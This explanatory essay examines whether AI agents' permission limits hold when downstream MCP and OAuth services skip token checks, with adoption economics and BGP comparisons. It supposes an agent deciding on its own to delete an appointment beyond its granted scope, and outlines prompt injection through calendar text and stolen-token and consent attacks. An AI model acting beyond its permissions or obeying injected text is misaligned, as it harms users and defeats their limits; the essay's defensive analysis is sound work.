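# When agent safety guarantees depend on every downstream service choosing to verify

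## How an agent's request reaches a service and what the service can check

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a person or an organisation by calling tools and online services. Other companies usually run those services. The person can limit the agent, for instance by letting it read only one calendar or by ending its access on Friday. Each request carries these limits inside a credential, a piece of data that represents the agent's permission. The limits take effect at a service only if the service verifies the credential, which means testing it before acting and refusing the request if the test fails. A service that skips the test will carry out requests that the limits forbid.

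Suppose a user tells an agent to move Thursday's client meeting to Friday. The agent has to change the event in a calendar, email the guests through an email service, and change the room in a booking tool. A different company runs each service, but all three accept sign-ins from a login service run by the user's employer. The user has allowed the agent to read and move calendar events (but not delete them), send email, and change existing room bookings.

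### The path of one request

The user types the instruction into an AI application. Many such applications reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application creates a separate component, an MCP client, for each connection to an MCP server. The calendar's server offers tools such as "move event". When the agent calls one, the server passes the instruction on to the calendar's API, the interface through which the calendar software accepts requests from other programs.

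| Part | Its job in the example | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| AI application | Runs the agent and asks the user for approval | An AI company, or the user's own computer |
| MCP client | Carries calls to one server and attaches the credential | Part of the AI application |
| MCP server | Offers "move event" and should check the credential | The calendar company, or an outside developer |
| API behind the server | Changes the event | The calendar company |
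| Issuer | Signs the user in and creates the credential | The user's employer |

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that different organisations often develop and operate the clients, servers and issuers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* likewise describes a typical deployment as a web of parties that may cross several organisational boundaries. For the meeting, the server and API steps each happen three times, so a single instruction passes at least six points where somebody can accept or refuse it.

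MCP is also designed so that no server can see into another or read the whole conversation. This protects the user, since the booking company has no reason to read the user's email. But it also means the calendar company can't tell how carefully the booking company checks requests.

### How the agent gets its token

Giving an agent the user's password is a crude way to grant it access. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) explains that the application then has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. The user can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it. OAuth, the standard family that MCP builds on, replaces the password with an access token, a credential for one application with stated limits. In MCP, the steps are roughly as follows.

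1. The client sends a request without a token. The calendar's MCP server refuses it with the error code 401 and points the client to the issuer.
2. The client opens the issuer's page in the user's browser and names the calendar server as the destination. The user signs in there and consents. The application never sees the password.
3. The issuer sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code.
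4. The client exchanges the code for a token. It has to add a secret that it made up before step 2, so a thief who intercepts only the code gets nothing.
5. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the calendar server.

Authorization is optional in MCP, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and many live servers ask for no token at all, as Zhou and colleagues found. Where a server does use OAuth, a simplified token for the calendar might look like this:

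```
issuer:     the employer's login service
audience:   the calendar company's MCP server
user:       employee 5821
client:     the AI application
scope:      events.read events.move
expires:    Thursday, 15:00
signature:  (computed by the issuer)
```

The audience is the service the issuer made the token for, and the scope is the list of actions the token permits. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* sets out the standard form of such a token, with short field names (iss, aud, sub, scope, exp). The issuer computes the signature from the contents with a key, so any later change to the contents makes the signature check fail. Some issuers instead use a reference token, a random string whose meaning the service looks up, for example by asking the issuer.

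This token authorizes the request only at the MCP server. If the API behind the server also uses OAuth, the server needs a second token from the API's own issuer. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received. The API therefore receives the server's token and has to rely on the server to have checked the agent's.

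### Six checks, and what happens without them

A service can check six things when the agent's request arrives. It may run only some of these checks, and passing one is little evidence that the request would pass the others.

The most basic check is whether the token is genuine. The calendar server compares the issuer named in the token with the one it trusts, then verifies the signature with that issuer's key. Bertocci requires the names to match exactly and the server to reject any token marked as unsigned. A server that skips this step would accept a token that anybody could make up for employee 5821, with permission to delete and an expiry date ten years away.

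The service can next check the token's audience field, which names the service the token is meant for. All three services trust the employer's login service, so the calendar server would accept the signature on a genuine booking token. If the calendar server never checks the audience field, a dishonest employee at the booking company, or an intruder there, could take the token the agent sends with every booking request and present it to the calendar server. Hardt and colleagues list this attack as "access token redirect". A strict check of the permitted actions might still stop it, because the token lists booking permissions, unless both services use the same word for a permission, such as "read".

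A valid token may not permit the action the agent requests. Suppose the agent finds a dentist's appointment in the Friday slot and decides to delete it. The token allows only reading and moving appointments, so the calendar server should return a 403 error, and the client can then ask the user for more permission. If the server checks only that the token is valid, it will delete the appointment. The standards give less detail on this check than on forgery. Bertocci explains step by step how to reject false and misdirected tokens, but leaves open how a service compares a token's permissions with the request.

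A request can carry a genuine token and ask for a generally permitted action, yet target something that belongs to somebody else. For example, another customer's agent might call the booking tool with its own valid token and the user's booking number. If the server checks only whether the caller may change bookings, it will cancel the user's room. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the same fault with handles, the reference numbers that servers issue to keep track of unfinished work. To confirm that the delegation comes from the right user, it proposes that servers store each handle under the user named in the verified token and reject it when anyone else presents it.

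A service needs separate tests for whether a token has expired and whether it has been revoked. It can check expiry by comparing the date in the token with the current time. Revocation is harder to check because a signed token looks the same after the user withdraws consent, so the service has to consult the issuer or some other record. Bertocci's list of required tests includes expiry but not revocation, so a service can follow the whole list and still admit the agent after consent is withdrawn, until the token expires. Short-lived tokens narrow that gap, though Hardt and colleagues recommend them for a different reason, to limit the damage when a token leaks. The example token in Bertocci's text, which is only an illustration, would last about 245 days. If the calendar server also ignores expiry, anyone who finds a copy of the token in an old log file can use it to open the calendar indefinitely.

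The last check is whether the party presenting the token is the one it was issued to. Most of the tokens in this example would be bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies the email token from the AI application's storage can write to clients in the user's name, and the email service will find a genuine signature, the right audience, a permitted action, the right user and an expiry date that has not passed. The Model Context Protocol warns that such requests look legitimate to the service. A thief who has only the token cannot use it if it is sender-constrained, because the sender must also prove knowledge of a secret. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens but do not require them.

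### Stating a limit and enforcing it

The issuer limits what the agent may do by writing "events.read events.move" into the token and signing it. Hardt and colleagues make the service "responsible for enforcing scopes" and also require it to verify on every request that the token was meant for it. The signature protects the wording of the limit against tampering, but nothing in the token can make a service read it, so a token that restricts the agent at a careful calendar company leaves it unrestricted at one that doesn't check. Hardt and colleagues also leave most interaction between issuer and service to optional extensions, so the core standard contains no step in which a service shows the issuer that it checks.

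The issuer can still enforce a user's withdrawal of consent by refusing to renew the agent's token. The client renews an expired token by sending a refresh token, a second credential that goes only to the issuer. If tokens last one hour and the issuer refuses the next renewal, the agent loses access within the hour at every service that honours expiry dates, but a service that ignores them can keep accepting the expired token.

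Computer security has had a principle for this problem, complete mediation, since 1975. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The principle also requires scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

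The principle came out of work on shared computers, where one system could control every program's access to every file. The agent's task has no such common checkpoint unless somebody builds one, because the calendar, the email service and the booking tool each control access separately. An OAuth token is also the kind of remembered result that calls for scepticism, because the issuer checks the policy once, when it creates the token, and the services rely on that decision afterwards. As Hardt and colleagues point out, this is simpler, since no service has to keep its own copy of the employer's policies, but it also leaves a delay between revoking access and the revocation taking effect.

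*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies the principle to agents by authorizing each tool call separately instead of granting one broad credential at the start. The move, the emails and the room change would then each need a separate decision, as would deleting the dentist's appointment, so every service on the path would have more to do.

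### The confused deputy

A service can check every access and still go wrong if it checks the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had a licence to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the billing information was lost.

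The operating system had checked the compiler's authority to write to the file, but it could not tell on whose behalf the compiler was acting. The compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare's programmers first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, credentials that each identify a file and authorise the program to write to it. To direct the compiler's output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, and the user had none.

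An MCP server is in much the same position as the compiler. The booking server may hold a credential that lets it change any customer's booking. If it acts on a booking number without checking whose booking it is, the API behind it accepts the request because the server's credential is valid.

The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a subtler case involving consent. Suppose an outside developer runs the booking tool's MCP server, which uses the same identity at the booking company's login page for every AI application that calls it. The user approves the connection once, and the login page records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers an application with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the login page finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The MCP server's authorization code then goes to the attacker, who exchanges it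 for a token. The login page checked for consent, but the user had given that consent for a different application. The guidance therefore requires such a server to obtain the user's consent for each application before it contacts the login page.

The MCP rules forbid a server from forwarding the client's token to the API. If a server does so anyway, the API may treat the token as already checked, even though the server has left that check to the API.

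The agent can be the confused deputy too. A guest might write instructions into the calendar event's description, and the agent might follow them when it reads the event. Surapani and colleagues treat this attack, called prompt injection, as a way around authorization, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted text. All six checks can pass, because the token is correct and the agent is its rightful holder. The scope still helps, because a calendar service that enforces it will refuse to delete events regardless of who prompted the request.

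### Why outsiders rarely see a check

When the agent moves the meeting, the calendar reports success, and it would do the same if the server had never checked the token. A service that checks tokens behaves differently from one that doesn't only when a request should fail, and an agent sends few such requests in ordinary use. Even the refusal in step 1 is only weak evidence that the server checks tokens, because a server can require a token and still accept any token it gets.

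The issuer can tell little more than the user about whether a service checks a token. A service can validate a signed token without contacting the issuer, and Bertocci notes that this is particularly common where different organisations run the service and the issuer. With a reference token, the issuer may receive a query from the service, but it does not learn whether the service acted on the answer.

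The AI application can't make up for this by reading the token either. Bertocci forbids it from looking inside, since the issuer and the service may change the format at any time. OAuth requires the issuer to tell the application when the granted scope differs from the one requested. It has no equivalent rule for the token's audience, meaning the services it is intended for. *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a proposed addition to OAuth, points out that an application has no standard way to confirm which services the issuer accepted as destinations.

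The user can see less of what happens beyond the MCP server, since neither the server's request to the API nor the credential it used is visible to them. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, if a server forwards tokens against the rules, the API's logs may attribute the request to another source, making an investigation harder.

To find out whether a service makes these checks, an employer has to send it requests that it should refuse. For example, it can send the calendar server an expired token, a token made for the booking tool, or a delete request with a token that only permits reading. Each test covers one check at one service, so the meeting requires eighteen tests at the three MCP servers, not counting tests of the APIs behind them.

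## What a guarantee is worth when only some services check

An employer who ran those tests would probably find that some services make a given check and others don't. The value of the agent's limits then depends on the share of services that check, and at least as much on what an attacker can reach from a service that doesn't.

### The chance that every service checks

Suppose each service checks with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n services on a task check is then p^n.

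| Chance that each service checks | All 5 check | All 20 check |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The table includes a 60% row because many live MCP servers require no token. An employer who wanted a 95% chance that all twenty services check would need each one to check with a probability of about 99.7%.

In practice the services are not independent, because many developers build on the same software library or rent the same login product. A careless default setting in one of these affects every service that uses it. If five services used one library that had a 60% chance of checking, all five would check with probability 60%, compared with 7.8% in the table. For n services that each check with probability p, the chance that all of them check can be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, to p. For five services at 95% each,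 that range is 75% to 95%, and the figure for independent services, 77%, is near the bottom. The average number of services that fail to check is the same across the range, but services that share a library all fail together.

The chance of checking also differs between services. If four large companies each have a 99% chance of checking and one small booking tool has a 60% chance, the chance that all five check is about 58%, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the booking tool.

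The average rate of checking also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose which service to target, though it is a fair guide to the risk from accidents. Suppose an agent has access to 100 services and 95 of them check. If the agent makes a mistake at a random service, there is a 5% chance that the service doesn't check. An attacker who can try the services in turn will always find one that doesn't, and each failed attempt takes only a request that is refused. Even if each service independently had a 99% chance of checking, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 didn't.

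### Contained and spreading harm

The damage done through a service that doesn't check may stop there. If the booking tool ignores scopes, for instance, an attacker can cancel rooms but can't touch the calendar. The expected loss is then a sum over the services, each counted by its chance of not checking. Harm spreads when one such service exposes what the others hold, so that a single gap puts the whole total at risk. With p_i for the chance that service i checks, L_i for the loss if it is abused, and an attacker who tries every service:

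```
contained:  expected loss = sum of (1 - p_i) × L_i
spreading:  expected loss = (1 - p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n) × (L_1 + L_2 + ... + L_n)
```

Take five services at which abuse would cost $10,000 each.

| Services that check | Loss if harm is contained | Loss if harm spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 |

When harm is contained, each service that starts to check saves $10,000, so partial adoption brings a proportional share of the full savings. When harm spreads, the first four services to check save nothing and the fifth prevents the entire loss, a pure weakest-link effect. If each service checks independently with a probability of 95%, the expected loss is $2,500 when harm is contained and about $11,300 when it spreads.

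Most real cases lie between the two, and a few features of the set-up make damage more likely to spread. Reusable tokens are the most obvious. If an intruder at the booking company copies a bearer token that the employer's login service made valid at all three services, the calendar and email services will accept it however carefully they check its audience. If the login service issued a separate token for each service instead, the audience check would contain the damage.

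Shared data also weakens limits that protect secrets. The calendar company may refuse every improper request, but a thief who can read the user's mailbox can get the same client names and meeting times from the invitations there. Copies matter less for limits on actions, since reading an invitation doesn't let anyone delete the event.

Some services also control access to others. An email account that receives password-reset links can be used to open other accounts, so a missing check there exposes far more than the mail. Prompt injection can also spread harm between services: a stranger who can edit a note in the booking tool may be able to misuse the email service through the agent.

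### Who has a reason to check

Each service does its own checking, but others share the benefit. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and the usual worry is free riding, in which people leave the effort to others. The severity of free riding depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the standard case, where efforts add up, with a weakest-link case, where only the smallest effort counts. He showed that the shortfall tends to be milder in the weakest-link case, because a participant who slacks reduces its own protection too and can't live off the others' work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in experiments and strongly confirmed it.

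Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares computer systems whose reliability depends on the participants' total effort with weakest-link systems, where it depends on the lowest effort. Each participant weighs the burden of its own effort against the value it receives if the system works. Suppose three services would choose efforts of 8, 6 and 2 if each were protecting only itself. When efforts add up, the most motivated service supplies 8 and the other two supply nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the best they can settle on is 2 each, because the least motivated service won't go higher and any effort the others make beyond 2 is wasted. They may also settle lower, even at zero, if each expects the others to do little.

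Varian found that if all participants have the same costs and benefits, their private choices under the weakest-link rule match the social optimum, however many participants there are. But when costs differ, adding participants makes a system more likely to include one whose cost of effort is very high, and its reliability falls. A user who connects a twentieth tool to an agent takes this risk, since the tool's developer may have few customers and little to lose.

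Varian also worked out which legal rule would correct the incentives. Where efforts add up, charging the losses to the participant who can prevent failure most cheaply is enough. Under the weakest-link rule, such strict liability is generally inadequate, because the system needs care from everyone and a participant who expects full compensation has little reason to take care. He recommended a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and only participants who fall below it pay. When harm is contained, the incentive problem seems simpler because a service that checks protects its own data, though the service may still have little reason to check if the user bears the whole loss.

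*A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models harm that spreads between participants, with computer worms in mind. A participant can suffer a direct attack or catch an infection from a neighbour, and can pay for protection. If protection is strong enough to stop both, each new buyer lowers everyone else's risk, which gives them less reason to buy. Participants then free ride, and adoption settles below the level that would be best for all.

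If protection stops only direct attacks, the incentive to buy it instead grows as others adopt it, because it is worth little while neighbours remain infected. Lelarge and Bolot plotted adoption for participants with ten neighbours on average, a 1% chance of direct loss, and a 50% chance of catching an infection from each infected neighbour. With those values, a loss of $1 million, and protection that always stops direct attacks, their formulas imply that everyone buys if protection costs less than about $70 and nobody buys if it costs more than $10,000. Between those prices, either universal adoption or no adoption can persist. When nobody has protection, infection reaches more than 99% of participants, so a single buyer who removes a 1% direct risk gains almost nothing.

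Lelarge and Bolot found that, at a fixed price, improving a security product may reduce the number who buy it, because some former buyers start to rely on the protection of those who still do. Khouzani, Sen and Shroff (2012), in *An Analytical Approach to the Adoption of Asymmetric Bidirectional Firewalls*, reached a similar result for internet providers. The better a firewall blocks attacks leaving a provider's own network, the fewer providers run one, because much of that benefit goes to other networks whether or not they have firewalls. Both results come from models with rational, well-informed participants, and software companies may not behave that way. Still, the results suggest that services need some outside incentive to adopt a check that mainly protects others.

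### The adoption threshold

Sometimes a check becomes more valuable to a service as others adopt it, perhaps because customers begin to expect it or because fewer careless services remain. Suppose each of 100 services would pay 10 a month to check and get a monthly benefit worth 2 + 0.2x, where x is the number of other services that check. A service that checks alone has a net loss of 8 a month. If 30 others check, its loss falls to 2, and if 40 do, it breaks even.

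Above that point, adoption keeps growing. If 45 services check, each of the remaining 55 would gain 11 by joining, at a cost of 10, so they join, and eventually every service gains 21.8. If only 35 check, each gains 8.8 from checking alongside 34 others, which is less than the cost, so it has a reason to stop. Adoption then falls to zero, even though the services and the technology are the same in both cases.

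Lowering the cost of checking lowers the threshold. If a free library cuts the cost from 10 to 6, adoption sustains itself above x = 20, and at any cost below 2 the first service will check even if no others do. Fining services that don't check has the same effect as cutting the cost by the same amount, so a fine of 4 also lowers the threshold to 20, and a fine above 8 removes it.

A mandate can work without covering every service, provided it covers enough of them. Suppose a large customer requires 42 services to check. With 41 others checking, each gets a benefit of 10.2, which is more than checking costs, so all 42 would continue voluntarily and the other 58 would have a reason to join. If the customer requires only 30, each of them loses 2.2 a month, nobody else joins, and the 30 stop checking when the requirement ends. A subsidy could also work. If the services joined one at a time and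 a sponsor covered each one's shortfall for its first month, the sponsor would pay 164 in total, against a combined gain of 1,180 a month once all 100 check.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) described the general form of this problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Where the example uses a straight line, they used a curve on which each additional adopter adds less than the one before. Such a curve with the same endpoints as the line would cross the cost before x = 40, so the example is somewhat pessimistic compared with their model. Besides mandates and subsidies, they proposed bundling the security feature with something users already want, and starting inside a single organisation that can collect most of the benefit.

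SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote computer securely, spread through adoption inside organisations. A company that switched its own machines to SSH got the full benefit almost at once. Companies also adopted IPsec, which protects internet traffic in general, for their private networks, but Ozment and Schechter found that this had not spurred its adoption elsewhere. Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, but by 2006 this partial mandate had not pushed the rest of the web past the adoption threshold.

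The 42 services in the example could also agree to start checking together, and none of them would lose anything. They hold back because they doubt whether the others will keep their word. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, described secure internet routing as a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag but one who tries it alone goes hungry, so each may prefer to hunt alone for something smaller. He proposed insurance for those who move early, or a vote that binds participants to their promises. He doubted that direct regulation would do as well, because lawmakers in many countries would first have to coordinate among themselves, and do so again for each new technology.

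All of this assumes that a service's benefit never falls as others adopt, an assumption Ozment and Schechter state explicitly. Free riding makes the benefit fall. If the benefit were 14 − 0.1x, the first services would adopt eagerly and adoption would stop at about 40. A mandate could push it to 60, but it would drift back once the mandate ended. Whether a temporary push is enough therefore depends on whether the benefit rises or falls as others adopt.

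### Why services accept requests they cannot verify

The threshold example leaves out a problem for any service that adds a new check. Until all honest senders adopt the protection, the service must decide what to do with requests that lack it. Accepting an unprotected request because the sender does not support the protection is called fallback.

Ozment and Schechter explained the dilemma for messages that carry proof of their sender. If every honest sender supplies proof, the receiver can treat any message without it as a forgery. When only some do, the receiver can't tell whether a message without proof is a forgery or comes from an honest sender who hasn't upgraded. If the receiver accepts such messages, it loses the main benefit of the check, but if it rejects them, it cuts off honest senders.

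Suppose the email service in the meeting example supports sender-constrained tokens, but many of its customers use older AI applications that can send only bearer tokens. The service would lose those customers if it required sender-constrained tokens, but if it keeps accepting both kinds, a thief can still get in with a stolen bearer token. It may then truthfully advertise that it supports the stronger protection, even though an attacker can avoid that protection by using a bearer token.

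Refusing unproven requests also raises the adoption threshold. Suppose the 100 services send requests to one another, and a service that refuses unproven requests loses 0.1 a month for each other service that hasn't adopted. Strict checking is then worthwhile only when at least 60 others have adopted, compared with just over 40 without that loss. The loss shrinks as adoption grows, which is why services tend to introduce a check in a permissive form and tighten it later, if at all.

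A receiver can escape the dilemma if it has a trustworthy way to learn which senders have adopted the scheme. SSH programs record which servers have proved their identity and check for the same proof next time, although an attacker present at the first connection can defeat this. Ozment and Schechter suggested that organisations publish a signed statement of adoption in the Domain Name System (DNS). A receiver could then refuse messages without proof from those organisations and still accept them from others.

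### A simulation of internet routing

Fallback, free riding and weakest links all appear in internet routing. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each run by an organisation such as an internet provider or a university. Networks announce which addresses they can reach through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. One later addition, origin validation, uses signed records of which network may announce which addresses. Another, path validation, verifies the whole chain of networks along a route. Path validation protects a route only if every network along it has adopted the scheme, so the p^n calculation applies again. If half of all networks adopted it at random, a route through four networks would be protected about 6% of the time.

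Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much path validation would add to origin validation before every network had adopted it. They simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks from September 2012. In each attack, one network used the old, unprotected protocol to falsely announce a direct link to a victim and attract the victim's traffic. They measured the average share of networks that still sent their traffic to the real destination. With origin validation alone, that share was at least 60%, because the false route was one step longer than a direct claim to be the victim, and many networks therefore chose a genuine route instead.

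The value of partial checking depended on how much weight network operators gave to security. A network normally prefers the cheapest route and, among equally cheap ones, the shortest. Lychev and colleagues tested three positions for security in that ranking. They used a survey of 100 network operators to see which position was most popular, though some did not answer the question.

| Where operators rank security | Operators who chose it | Most networks that could avoid the attack | Largest possible gain over origin validation |
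|---|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | 10% | nearly 100% | about 40 points |
| Below cost, above length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Below cost and length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

These are upper limits for any pattern of adoption, and realistic patterns did worse. In one simulation, about half of all networks adopted, including 17 large content providers. The share of networks where attacks on those providers failed then rose by at least 26 percentage points when networks ranked security first, but by only 9.4 points when they ranked it below cost and 4 points when they ranked it last.

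Fallback accounts for much of the difference. An adopter has to accept unprotected routes to stay in contact with networks that haven't adopted, and an attacker can exploit this by offering an unprotected route that looks cheaper or shorter. Lychev and colleagues traced one case on the map, in which a web-hosting company had a protected route straight to a large provider but had to pay for it. During the attack, a neighbouring network that charged nothing offered a false route. The company had no way to know the route was false and switched to it, even though the protected route was still available.

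Adopters gained more when adoption started with medium-sized providers, although earlier researchers had suggested starting with the largest. When all 13 of the largest providers and their small customer networks adopted, about 20% of the map, the average improvement for the adopters was below 0.2 points under either of the two rankings that put cost first. Most networks pay to reach the largest providers, so almost any false route looks cheaper. When 13 medium-sized providers and their customers adopted instead, the improvement was about 1 point.

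More adoption could even leave a network worse off. One Polish network, which had not adopted path validation, had a genuine route of three steps and a false one of five, and it took the shorter. Its provider then adopted path validation and switched to a protected but longer route. This lengthened the Polish network's genuine route to six steps, so it chose the false one and sent its traffic to the attacker. Such cases were rare in the simulations, and networks without protection more often benefited from their neighbours' adoption. This harm can't occur if networks rank security last when choosing routes, because they then never take a longer route for the sake of security. Ozment and Schechter assume that further adoption never reduces an adopter's benefit, but this doesn't cover non-adopters such as the Polish network.

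Lychev and colleagues also warned against measuring security by counting protected routes in normal conditions. Many of those routes disappeared during an attack, and many of the rest belonged to networks that would have avoided the attack anyway. Counting the services that support a check may similarly overstate its value if those services still accept requests without it.

Lychev and colleagues simulated only one simple attack, on a 2012 map, and the surveyed operators were saying what they would do with a technology they didn't yet have. The main trends still held when Lychev and colleagues added more than 550,000 possible missing links to the map.

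Since then, operators have adopted origin validation widely and path validation hardly at all. Noction's *ASPA RPKI cryptographic upgrade for BGP path security*, a vendor's overview, reports that more than half of the world's routes have origin records, while BGPsec, the standard for path validation, has "near-zero deployment". An origin record works only if other networks check it. According to SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly*, almost every high-traffic network now does, and adoption by smaller networks matters less because the large ones block false announcements before they spread. Origin records also work like the signed statements that Ozment and Schechter wanted, because a network can reject an announcement that contradicts a record and still accept addresses that have no record.

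APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reported that adoption of the record system in Indonesia rose from under 1% in 2021 to over 90% in 2026. The campaign included workshops, emails warning members that their announcements were insecure, and a decision by a national internet body that APNIC called a major "forcing function". This closely resembles the combination of lower cost and mandate in the threshold example, although APNIC's account doesn't separate their effects.

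Origin validation still can't stop the attack that Lychev and colleagues simulated. *Securing BGP ASAP*, a more recent simulation study, draws on measurements of real adoption and concludes that attackers will now move to forged-origin hijacks, in which the attacker's false route ends at the rightful network. The proposed defence is Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA). Each network publishes a list of the providers it buys connections from, so that others can reject implausible routes. In those simulations ASPA gave significant protection even under partial adoption and did much better than BGPsec, which, unlike ASPA, needs every network along a route to sign it.

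By early 2026, about 0.5% of networks had published an ASPA record, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). By July, APNIC's members could publish these records, as *ASPA at APNIC* (2026) announced. Router support for checking the records also needs work, and MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026) called on router makers to bring it from experimental to production quality.

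## MCP servers: common rules, separate enforcement

MCP is only two years old, and its rules have covered authorization since March 2025, whereas network operators are adding checks to a routing system that is decades old. All MCP servers can follow the same published rules, but each developer decides how many to implement, so the level of checking may differ among the servers an agent connects to.

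### Five versions of the rules

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. Zhou and colleagues trace this to MCP's original use, connecting an AI application to tools on the same computer, where the server runs inside the user's trusted environment. Developers could also put servers on the internet, but they had to devise their own authorization checks.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for March 2025 lists a new authorization framework based on OAuth. Servers that adopted it had to validate tokens and refuse invalid ones. The Model Context Protocol (2025) text was inconsistent about expired tokens, requiring servers to refuse them in one passage but only recommending that servers enforce expiry in another. Clients had to attach a token to every request and use PKCE, a safeguard that ties a login to the application that started it. They also had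 to look for the token issuer at the server's own web address, so the simplest arrangement was for a server to issue its own tokens.

In June 2025 the rules separated the role of issuing tokens from that of accepting them. A server now had to publish a document naming its token issuer, which could be another organisation, such as the user's employer. Because several servers could now share an issuer, the rules explicitly required each server to check that a token was made for it (an audience check) and forbade it to accept or pass on any others. Clients had to name the intended server whenever they requested a token. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, this was meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

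The audience check depends on three parties. The client names the server, the issuer writes that name into the token, and the server checks that the name matches its own. The June rules bind the client and the server, but Model Context Protocol (2025) states that the protection works only when the issuer supports the feature. If the issuer ignores the name, the server receives tokens without a usable audience. The server must then refuse every token or break the rule, unless it has another way to confirm that a token is meant for it.

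The November 2025 version mainly changed how an issuer learns which application is requesting access, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). It also required clients to refuse any issuer that does not announce support for PKCE.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol was its largest revision since launch, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Until then, a client and a server opened their connection with a handshake, and later requests could belong to the same session. The revision removed both, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Clients must also store each issuer's credentials separately and never use them with another issuer. The Agentic AI Foundation presents these authorization changes as a response to deployments in which each party has to validate its trust relationships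 explicitly.

| Version | New duties for servers that follow the rules | New duties for clients |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | None |
| March 2025 | Validate tokens and refuse invalid or expired ones | Send a token with every request; use PKCE |
| June 2025 | Name their issuer; accept only tokens made for them | Name the intended server when requesting a token |
| November 2025 | No new token checks | Refuse issuers that do not announce PKCE |
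| July 2026 | Handle each request without a protocol session | Check the issuer's name in login replies; keep each issuer's credentials separate |

### Optional as a whole, binding in detail

Authorization has been "OPTIONAL" in every version of the Model Context Protocol since March 2025. In internet standards, the capitalized word "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and "OPTIONAL" a free choice. Under the current version, a server that supports authorization and works over the internet SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. The duties in the table are nearly all MUSTs, but they apply only to servers and clients that have chosen to follow those rules.

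Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for internet servers from March 2025, but the requirements apply only to servers that adopt the OAuth rules. A calendar server that lets anybody call its tools breaks no MCP rule. If it asks for a fixed key instead of an OAuth token, it departs from a recommendation. If it adopts the OAuth rules and then, for example, skips the audience check, it breaks a requirement. MCP support is therefore no evidence that a server checks anything.

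The specification advises against using the OAuth rules for servers that run on the user's own computer. It has them take credentials from their environment instead, typically from settings the user fills in beforehand.

The rules also barely cover the API behind the server. They ban forwarding the client's token but otherwise don't specify how the server proves its identity to the API (Stack Overflow, 2026). The server might use a password, a key or an OAuth token. In the meeting example, the common rules therefore cover the checks at the three MCP servers but leave the checks at the three APIs to the companies that run those APIs.

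Some of the binding rules contain a fallback. Since July 2026, before a client hands over the code from a login reply, it must check that the issuer's name in the reply matches the name it expected. When the name is missing, the client must reject the reply if the issuer has announced that it always includes its name, but otherwise the client proceeds. The announcement serves much the same purpose as the statements of adoption that Ozment and Schechter proposed. The Model Context Protocol maintainers expect a later version to require issuers to include their names.

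### What a survey of live servers found

To find out what servers do in practice, Zhou and colleagues searched for text typical of MCP servers on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index devices and services on the public internet. After removing repeated addresses, they had 28,715 candidates. A program then sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied in the right form. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

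| What the server asked for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| An OAuth token | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

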